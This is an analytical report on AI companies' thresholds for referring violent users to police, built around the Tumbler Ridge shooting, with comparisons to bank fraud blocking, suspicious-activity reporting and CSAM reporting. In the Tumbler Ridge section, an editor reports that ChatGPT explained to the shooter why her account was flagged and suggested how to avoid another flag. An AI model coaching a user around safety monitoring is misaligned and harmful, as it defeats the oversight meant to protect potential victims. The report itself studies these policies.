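That month, OpenAI's automated system flagged the future shooter's ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

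The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but according to O'Leary the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. On 10 February 2026 the shooter, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself.

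Mother Jones (2026), partly retelling a Wall Street Journal report, describes a group of OpenAI staff debating whether to notify the police before company leaders decided that the case fell below the threshold. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that some of the safety staff wanted to alert the police. Vennavally-Rao also interviewed Mark Follman, a Mother Jones editor who had read large parts of both of the shooter's ChatGPT accounts. Follman found long fantasies about mass killing and reported that ChatGPT had explained to the shooter why OpenAI flagged the first account and suggested how to avoid another flag.

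British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. Thirty people who were at the school during the attack had sued earlier that month, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested the allegations in either case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence it. His specific denials concern who made the decision and why, not whether the reviewers recommended a referral.

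In every version of events, the system flagged the first account and people read the conversations. Cheon and colleagues therefore conclude that the case depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold, not on whether it could find such conversations. If the plaintiffs are right about public relations, the company's incentives also played a part.

That conclusion covers only the first account. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second and got no answer. In a court filing described by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The reported figures do not separate the two accounts. If many of the refusals came after the ban, the model kept refusing dangerous requests while nobody at the company knew that the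 user had returned. OpenAI could have used a running count of refusals to flag the account.

### Whether a referral would have helped

British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". But the police already knew the shooter. Mother Jones reports that officers went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they took guns from the home and later returned them. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily.

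This history could have made a referral more useful, because the combined evidence was stronger than what either OpenAI or the police had alone. OpenAI had seen the conversations but probably didn't know about the fire or the hospital stay, while the police knew about the fire and the guns but had not seen the conversations.

The police had already intervened and the attack still happened, which is also a reason to doubt that a referral would have prevented it. The guns used in the shooting were not the ones officers had seized and returned. A single visit after a referral in June 2025 might have changed nothing. The referral would have had to lead to something that still mattered eight months later, such as treatment, regular contact or a search for other weapons. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones of "many cases" in which police did not respond appropriately to reports.

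The ban ended OpenAI's view of the first account without giving anyone else the evidence. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk by sending the person to "some alternative chatbot". In fact, the shooter went back to ChatGPT, where OpenAI could have recognised her but did not. When a user seems dangerous, a ban without a referral to the police may be worse than leaving the account open, provided that someone watches it closely and the model refuses to help.

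### The revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user may now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

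In a letter dated 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least part of that work seems to have come before the shooting. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, a much smaller set than all new flags. The letter does not mention such a check.

Hindsight also makes it easier to say that a case deserved a referral. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with similar ones that led to no violence and give them all to reviewers who did not know the outcomes. If the reviewers referred the shooter's account but also most of the others, the new criteria would catch more cases by reporting many more harmless people.

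### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. It did not say which countries received them or how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also gave no earlier figure (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new criteria have increased referrals.

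OpenAI made at least 66 referrals a month in the third quarter, far more than the number of emergency requests it received from governments, which totaled 28 in the first half of 2026, or fewer than five a month. But few users are referred. Based on the 800 million users that Mother Jones cited in April, OpenAI made about one referral for every 4 million people over the quarter.

OpenAI also said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and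 argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The 54 days began around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200.

The other report describes a cyberstalking case in Florida. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) may be about the same case. It describes how a man repeatedly entered detailed plans to murder his former girlfriend and was arrested after OpenAI told the FBI. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, which is not an official OECD view, the referral plausibly prevented harm.

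Both men may have been dangerous, but neither case proves that an attack would otherwise have happened. Anthropic's referral of the Claude user arrested in Lee County, Florida, may have stopped a shooting, or it may have led to a felony charge against someone who was only writing in what she called a diary. The charge is for written threats, so the conversation itself is the alleged crime, and a conviction would not show that she meant to carry out the threats.

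OpenAI could get better evidence by asking the police how often they discovered a weapon, a list of targets or other preparations, and how often they found nothing of concern. It could also compare users just above its threshold with users just below it. If the second group later committed as much violence as the first, the referrals probably prevented little. But serious violence is so rare that a few hundred cases might show no difference even if referrals worked.

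OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any other specific measure.

### How likely an attack must be

A referral threshold can be stated as a probability. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, and q the chance that a referral prevents the attack. B is the harm of an attack, and C is the harm of a wrongful referral, meaning one about a person who would not have attacked anyone. On average, a referral then prevents harm of p × q × B and causes harm of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when:

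p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by qB + C gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (qB + C)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful referral (B = 1,000 and C = 1), and a referral has a 10% chance of preventing it. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, so the company should report even a user it considers 98% likely to be harmless.

The threshold depends heavily on how often the police follow up. If they rarely do, referrals prevent fewer attacks but still expose innocent people to harm, so the threshold rises. The table shows this for two values of C, with B fixed at 1,000.

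| Chance that a referral prevents the attack (q) | Threshold if C = 1 | Threshold if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |

Making the police response ten times less effective raises the certainty a company needs before making a referral by as much as making a wrongful referral ten times more harmful. If referrals never prevent anything, that threshold reaches 100% and the company should make none.

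A 1% threshold can justify a very large number of wrongful reports. In the earlier example of 100 million scanned conversations, two checks that shared some of their errors left 90 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones flagged. Nearly 1.8% of the flags were correct, which is above the threshold, so a company that could not separate them further would report them all. If each dangerous conversation came from a different future attacker, the reports would prevent nine attacks, a benefit of 9,000 on this scale, and the harm from wrongful reports would be 5,000. But so many reports could leave the police with less time for each. If q fell from 10% to 5%, the benefit would drop to 4,500 and the policy would do more harm than good. The right threshold for one company therefore depends on how many reports the police already receive from everyone else.

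Waiting until an attack is imminent usually yields stronger evidence but leaves the police less time to act. Before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT how to operate a shotgun about three minutes before he began firing, according to chat logs described by Mother Jones. No reviewer could have read that message and sent help in time. Earlier, he had mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters and when the student union would be busiest. Each of those earlier messages has innocent explanations, but together they might have supported an earlier referral.

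In a hypothetical case, p might be 2% and q 20% a month before an attack. An hour before, p might be 30% and q only 1%. With the same B and C as before, the expected net benefit is about 3.0 for the early referral and about 2.3 for the late one. The early referral is better, even though it is more likely to be about a harmless person.

The formula has two serious weaknesses. Reviewers cannot reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk by reading a conversation, so they look for facts such as a named target or a recently bought weapon. The values of B and C are also moral judgments. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" does not correspond to a particular number, and two reviewers could apply it to the same conversation and reach opposite decisions.

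### What the companies' policies say

Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six US companies. The table summarises what each company says about referrals made without a government request.

| Company | Risks that may lead to a referral | Who decides | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Law enforcement |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated | Law enforcement |
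| Meta | Emergencies such as a risk of death; also fraud and threats to rights or property | Not stated | Law enforcement and other authorities |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Law enforcement and other government bodies |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | Not stated |

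OpenAI's safety notice limits police referrals to violence against others. This policy looks the narrowest of the six companies', and it is the only one that keeps self-harm cases away from the police. But OpenAI's privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property, and OpenAI does not say which document takes precedence. If the privacy policy does, none of the six companies has limited referrals to threats of violence.

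No company says exactly which facts lead it to report a user to the police. None requires an identifiable target before it makes a report, and none promises to tell users afterwards that it has reported them. No company says that its criteria differ between countries, although a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that the triggers can vary with national rules.

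A company may also take steps that its policy documents leave out. Anthropic's documents do not mention human review before a referral, but a human team read the messages in the Lee County case. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what users can find out than of how carefully each company decides.

Cheon and colleagues propose that companies normally refer a user to the police only when a risk is serious, imminent and aimed at an identifiable person, place or group. They would allow an exception if the user has made concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, and a human reviewer has confirmed both the intent and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Angry messages about wanting to kill someone would not justify a referral without a plan or preparations. Too little of the June 2025 conversations is public to tell whether they would have met this standard.

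### What the law allows and requires

The emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It covers only communications that relate to the emergency. Even if this law governs chatbots, a company that sincerely fears an imminent attack has considerable freedom to report it. The exception fits less well when a user seems dangerous but has given no sign of acting soon, and OpenAI's more flexible criteria may cover such cases.

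Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has long had two exceptions that could cover a referral. A company may report information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. It may also disclose information to someone who needs it in an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or safety. A company that relies on the emergency exception must tell the user in writing without delay, but none of the six companies promises to do so in its policies.

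Both countries' laws permit these disclosures but don't require them, so the lawsuits rest instead on a duty to protect people from a known danger. The main American precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case. The court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited the duty to cases where the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

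OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. In the December 2026 filing that Bot Mutiny describes, it said its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". The comparison is weak in some ways, because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and owes a duty of care from the start, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But OpenAI also invites people to confide in its product, employs staff to assess threats and had already studied this account closely. A court could impose a narrow duty that begins only once human reviewers have identified a serious danger. That might, however, give companies a reason to review less, unless the duty also covered dangers they should have noticed.

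OpenAI also argued, in motions of September 2026, that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province chose California because OpenAI made its decision there. In November, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

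OpenAI also asked the court to seal the shooter's conversations, but the judge allowed only narrow redactions. If the June 2025 messages become public, outsiders can assess whether the reviewers had evidence of a credible plan.

A statute could settle the matter faster than the courts. After the shooting, Canadian authorities promised rules requiring technology companies to report threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats because the people now overseeing safety are "the same people who make money".

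### Objections to a lower threshold

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and most violent thoughts never lead to violence. A lower threshold for referral sends more of these conversations about violence to the police. A referral can include private information unrelated to any threat, about the user and about people who never used the service. Because companies do not promise to tell users about referrals, someone whom the police investigate and clear might never learn why the police investigated them.

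The police response can also be harmful. Cheon and colleagues cite research warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary commitment to hospital. Armed officers who expect a mass shooter may frighten or even kill a confused or suicidal person. On the scale used above, where an attack that kills eight people might count as 1,000, each death would count as 125, so it would take one death in every 125 wrongful referrals to add 1 to C. More common harms, such as weeks in jail or a lost job, could therefore affect the threshold more than rare deaths do, especially if the police often arrest first and investigate later.

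Another objection is that some people who need help may stay silent if they expect a chatbot to call the police. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract official attention. In another study that Cheon and colleagues cite, fear of forced treatment led some people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. These studies are about governments and doctors, so they cannot show how many chatbot users would hold back. But if the effect is large, it should be counted in C. If each wrongful referral did 1 unit of harm to its subject and 9 more by discouraging others from seeking help, the threshold would rise from about 1% to 9%.

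Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a person is moving towards violence, answer that fear of over-reporting is a familiar reason people miss attackers. A relative, teacher or colleague often sees one warning sign, worries about being unfair and tells nobody, so no one puts the signs together. One US specialist told Mother Jones that organisations "talk themselves out of it" even after recording their concern. A company that reads only a user's messages likewise sees only some of the signs. It cannot check whether the person owns a gun or has recently been in hospital, while a trained team can.

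This is a good argument for giving somebody else the information, but the recipient need not be armed officers. A threat assessment team that includes mental health staff and police could first check what other agencies know, then choose a visit, an offer of treatment or no action. That would make wrongful referrals less harmful and useful ones more effective, and both changes would lower the threshold for referral. It would not help much in places without such a team, and a company with users all over the world may not know which places have one.

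Limiting how a referred conversation can be used later would also reduce the harm. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should have to give separate approval before anyone tries to punish a user for the conversation itself, though prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes. They also want companies to publish which facts lead to a referral, but not how the detection system works. Clear rules might reassure someone who only wants to vent, but a careful attacker would also learn from them what to leave out.

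Companies can sometimes alert someone other than the police, such as a parent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its policies on violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may still have been 17 when OpenAI banned her in June 2025, so a similar alert might have reached her mother, but only if they had linked their accounts. Parents may know about weapons or a recent crisis that a reviewer can't see, but they may also ignore the alert or be in danger themselves.

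Helplines are another option. The Philippine broadcaster DZRH reports that ThroughLine, a contractor that connects AI users in crisis with 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, is considering a similar service for people who show signs of extremism. It would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to real-world support. Referring someone to such a service could be justified at a much lower level of risk than telling the police, because a mistaken offer of help does little harm. But the service depends on the user's cooperation, and someone determined to attack can close the conversation.

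## How banks act on fraud and how their reports to the state are used

Banks have reported suspicious customers to the authorities for decades, in far greater numbers than AI companies have. They also block fraudulent card payments without involving the authorities. The two practices have very different results, mainly because of who can act on a flag and who pays when nobody acts.

### Blocking a stolen card

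When someone tries to pay with a stolen card, the bank that issued it can refuse the payment within seconds, without proving a crime or knowing who is using the card. If the refusal was a mistake, the real customer can usually confirm the payment and try again. If the bank wrongly lets a payment through, the customer will probably notice and complain. The bank therefore learns about many of its mistakes and can use them to improve its software.

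Banks also have a financial reason to stop this fraud. British customers are legally protected against unauthorised fraud, in which someone else makes a payment without their permission. FF News reports that they get a full refund in more than 98% of cases, so the bank often bears the loss.

British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade body. This figure covers cheques and remote banking as well as cards. Criminals still stole £703.4 million through unauthorised fraud, 5% less than in 2024, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Online purchases with stolen card details made up the largest part, £423.5 million. Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* reports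 3.2 million such cases, an average of about £130 each.

Few offenders seem to face any consequence beyond the refused payment. The banks fund a specialist police unit for payment crime, which has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, or about 50 a year. Other police teams also pursue fraudsters, including some that victims report, and one conviction can cover thousands of stolen cards. Even so, a bank's main aim is to keep the money safe, which it can do without anyone finding the thief.

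### When the customer makes the payment

Banks are less successful at stopping fraud when a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. Since late 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse many of these victims. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules. Total losses from this fraud still rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, which suggests that banks had not failed to stop it only because customers bore the loss.

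The rise was uneven, with losses from investment scams growing by 40% to a record while losses from impersonation and invoice scams fell to record lows. The rules may have prevented a larger increase, but banks have weaker evidence in these cases because the real customer logs in as usual and wants to make the payment. UK Finance found that 66% of such fraud begins online, where a bank can't see the fake advert or the messages that persuaded the victim. The trade body uses this figure to argue that technology companies should share the cost, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, making banks pay for fraud doesn't give them information that another company holds.

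An AI company's ban resembles a blocked card payment. The company acts alone, on evidence that might not support a conviction, and the offender can try again. A blocked request is even closer because the user keeps the account. But the harm from chatbot misuse usually falls on outsiders, so an AI company has less financial reason than a bank to prevent it. Reselling and distillation are exceptions because they cost the company money directly. If AI companies respond to losses as banks do, they should pursue these abuses hardest, and Anthropic's bans of large networks of fraudulent accounts fit that pattern.

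### Two kinds of report

US law requires banks to file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A suspicious activity report (SAR) covers transactions totalling at least $5,000 that the bank suspects involve crime. A currency transaction report (CTR) covers cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. A busy restaurant could trigger one every week by depositing its takings. Only the SAR involves a judgement like the one an AI company makes before a referral.

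Neither report stops the money from moving. FinCEN stores the reports in a database, and a law enforcement agency has to find the relevant one and decide to investigate. The bank gains little directly from reporting, since laundered money usually costs it nothing and may bring in fees. It reports largely because regulators can punish it for failing to.

US financial firms filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, about 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of them. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The two periods share nine months, so the sources probably count reports differently. Currency transaction reports are far more common, with 20.5 million filed in fiscal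 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

### How many reports lead to a response

The best available figure on the use of suspicious activity reports (SARs) comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, for which 19 large US banks described their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, they would have received about one inquiry for every 625 alerts.

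The institute represents large banks, which want lighter reporting rules. Its figure also leaves out investigators who used a report without contacting the bank, but the inquiries it does count may not have led to charges. In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU were investigated further. That estimate covers what authorities did with the reports they received, so it is not directly comparable with a survey of banks.

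The figures for CTRs are more precise but concern a different kind of report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 167 million CTRs in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to access about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in that period. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Through both routes combined, agencies accessed less than 3% of the same reports in fiscal 2023 alone.

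Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the key details in a list of search results without opening a report. Agencies have also had more time to access older reports, and by the end of the period they had accessed 7.6% of the CTRs filed in 2014.

### The reports as an archive

Defenders of the system reply that investigators use the reports as a searchable archive, looking up people they already suspect. A report becomes useful if it mentions one of those people. On this view, the share of reports that investigators use is a poor measure of the system's value.

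Surveys and search records support this view. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% of surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. Agencies with direct access to the database of these reports searched it in about 133,000 cases in 2018. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), searched it in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025 (IRS, 2026).

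*Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) makes clear that the 94% figure counts cases that investigators searched against the data, not cases that began with a report. The IRS also gives 89.3% as the share "initiated from a SAR". That share and the shares for two other forms add up to 100%, so they probably cover only investigations that began with one of the three forms.

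| Kind of report | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | Reports accessed through the main portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% of those filed |
| CTR | Reports that led to an inquiry to the bank, 2017 | 0.44% on average |
| SAR | Reports that led to an inquiry to the bank, 2017 | Median of 4% |
| SAR, CTR and other bank reports | IRS criminal cases searched against the database, fiscal 2025 | 94% of cases |

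The first three rows show shares of reports and the last shows a share of investigations, so the four figures can all be true. A small share of reports can serve nearly every investigation if the database is large enough.

Agencies are also more likely to access reports that contain many names. In fiscal 2023, they accessed 52% of CTRs with more than 50 names, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. These reports match more searches, but some officials told GAO that they are hard to interpret and often produce false matches.

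The CTR requirement can help expose criminals even when nobody reads the reports, because many offenders split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the $10,000 rule. Banks look for this behaviour, known as structuring, and reported more than 900,000 instances in SARs each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

The archive argument is weaker when used to justify collecting every report. GAO estimated that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with ordinary SARs and no CTRs. From 2020 to 2022, only about 35 IRS criminal cases a year began with a CTR. A better measure of the archive's value would be the share of investigations in which a report supplied important information that investigators could not easily have found elsewhere.

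### How penalties can make reports less useful

A bank can also file reports mainly to avoid blame or a fine, which is called defensive reporting. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, developed a mathematical model of how this can weaken enforcement. The model has five steps:

1. A transaction is either legal or money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it, which gives a high or low warning signal that is usually right.
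3. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, and each report costs it money.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. After a high signal, the chance of laundering is 8.3%. After a low signal it is only 0.11%, so an efficient bank would report only the high signals. But the bank will report a low signal too if:

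chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it without a report × fine > cost of a report

If the government would uncover 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $100, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 per transaction, the bank doesn't monitor unless the fine is at least about $680,000.

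In the model, the government investigates harder when laundering is more likely. The table shows what happens if the bank moves from selective reporting to reporting everything.

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions reported | 10.8% | 100% |
| Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Share of laundering the government uncovers | 67% | 9% |

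If the bank reports every transaction, the government uncovers 9%, the same as if the bank filed nothing, because the reports don't help it choose where to look. Raising fines therefore helps at first and then does harm.

Takáts suggests lowering excessive fines or charging banks a fee for each report. He also warns that cheaper reporting, like higher fines, can lead banks to report too much. If software cut the cost of a report in this example from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine reached about $890,000. A fine of $2 million, which encouraged selective reporting at the old cost, would now lead the bank to report everything.

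The model depends on strong assumptions. The bank is never certain that a transaction is innocent, it pays no penalty for a needless report, and the amount of laundering stays the same whatever the government does. In the model, the government also cannot see how strong the bank's suspicion was, but a real SAR contains a written account, and Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* notes that investigators often search this text. The model also assumes that the government uses reports to choose whom to investigate. Extra reports do less harm when investigators are looking up a known suspect, because they lose little time to reports about other people.

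### Evidence for and against the model

US data from 1996 to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports grew steeply. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts quotes a 2005 warning from FinCEN that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutions could have fallen for reasons other than the extra reports, such as investigators moving to other crimes.

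*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected and uninspected banks among 736 that operated in Italy in 2012 and 2013. An inspection led a bank to file about 18% more reports, mainly when the authorities followed it with formal action. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk of each one. High-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar proportions, so the share of high-risk reports stayed about the same.

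The banks' own ratings were less reliable. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports they rated high-risk but only 7% more they rated low-risk. The intelligence unit's ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely seen more risk or wanted to appear more diligent.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012, after banks had gained more freedom to judge what was suspicious. They found that needless reports had probably increased. They also concluded that banks missed less laundering, but they inferred this from a theoretical model because nobody can count the laundering that banks miss.

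These results show that more reports need not mean worse ones. They don't refute Takáts, since he also predicts that moderate pressure will improve reporting. To find out whether US penalties are now too high, researchers would need to know how useful reports were before and after a change in penalties, but US authorities have collected little of that information.

### The missing feedback

Customers tell a bank's card-fraud team when it makes a mistake, but the staff who write suspicious activity reports often get no feedback. A bank that doesn't know which reports helped can't safely stop filing the useless ones, so the lack of feedback encourages defensive reporting even when fines are moderate.

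Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on bank reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied the required figures. The first annual report relied instead on descriptions and on statistics FinCEN already had. It omitted data from two agencies that tracked some uses, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

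The agencies' computer systems often don't link a bank report to the result of a case. Officials also disagree about what counts as using a report, and some leave the reports out of court documents. In its 2024 study, GAO estimated that only 13% of law enforcement agencies tracked their use of currency transaction reports (CTRs).

The Justice Department has since surveyed its agencies about what they could record, and its second annual report contained more statistics. GAO now lists both of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. But the second report still had no outcome figures specifically for CTRs, and GAO says only that the department "may be able to" provide more statistics in the future.

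### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have recently tried to make reporting cheaper and more useful. In its review of fiscal 2025, FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. It also changed its procedures in 2025 to identify more law enforcement agencies that should have direct access to the database. The IRS has started CI-FIRST, a programme in which its investigators work with banks on writing better SARs.

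Banks also receive general feedback from FinCEN, which publishes analyses of patterns across many reports (FinCEN, 2026). One of these, *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*, drew on 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025. Banks can learn from it which patterns to look for, such as payments along common migration routes, but not whether their own reports helped anyone. It also shows that reports can be useful together even if no single one leads to a case.

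None of these sources shows that the reforms have led to more convictions or a larger share of useful reports. The record number of SARs in 2025 suggests that banks have not become more selective, although some changes are too recent to have had much effect. Civil penalties also remain heavy, at more than $1.3 billion in FinCEN's fiscal 2025 figures.

A higher cash threshold would reduce the number of CTRs much faster. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies worry that they would lose useful intelligence if thresholds were higher.

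SARs take longer to write because they require judgement. A Bank Policy Institute survey, reported by Consumer Finance Monitor, found that completing one took an average of 21.4 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. If the survey is right, cutting needless SARs would free many people to investigate the remaining alerts more carefully.

### What this means for referrals by AI companies

An AI company's referral to the police resembles a SAR because the company describes its suspicion, somebody else must act, and the company may never learn what happened. But referrals are far fewer. OpenAI makes about 200 in a quarter, while US firms file roughly a million SARs in the same time. Police could read every one of those referrals, and each can include the conversation itself, which lets them judge how strong the evidence is.

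That could change if AI companies faced heavy penalties for missed cases and none for needless referrals. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting already create some of this pressure, and the reporting duties that some governments are considering could add to it. The model suggests that such a duty would work best with moderate penalties and a safeguard that discourages needless reports, such as required human review before each referral.

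The archive argument applies only partly to AI misuse. A stored report cannot stop an attack planned for tonight if nobody reads it. It might still help if police look someone up after a fire or a school threat and find an earlier warning from an AI company. But such an archive would also store the conversations of many harmless people, which reveal far more about them than a record of a large cash deposit does.

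## Reports of child sexual exploitation and the investigators who receive them

US law already requires AI companies to report one kind of misuse, child sexual exploitation. A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child over the internet to commit a sexual offence.

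Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company's duty to report begins when it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains that companies do not have to monitor users or search for CSAM. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

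The law leaves the quality of a report largely to the company. Most fields on the CyberTipline form are optional, according to Shelby Grossman, who led a 2024 Stanford study of the system, in Moderated Content's *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report*. Companies can be fined for reporting too little but not for reporting too much, which encourages defensive reporting, as in banking.

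### From the company to a detective

NCMEC tries to work out where the people in a report are. If they are in the United States, it usually sends the report to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. A task force can close a report, investigate it or pass it to a local police department that it has trained. More departments have been joining this network, but Grossman heard of some that left. The reports added to their work, and some feared liability if they investigated one too slowly.

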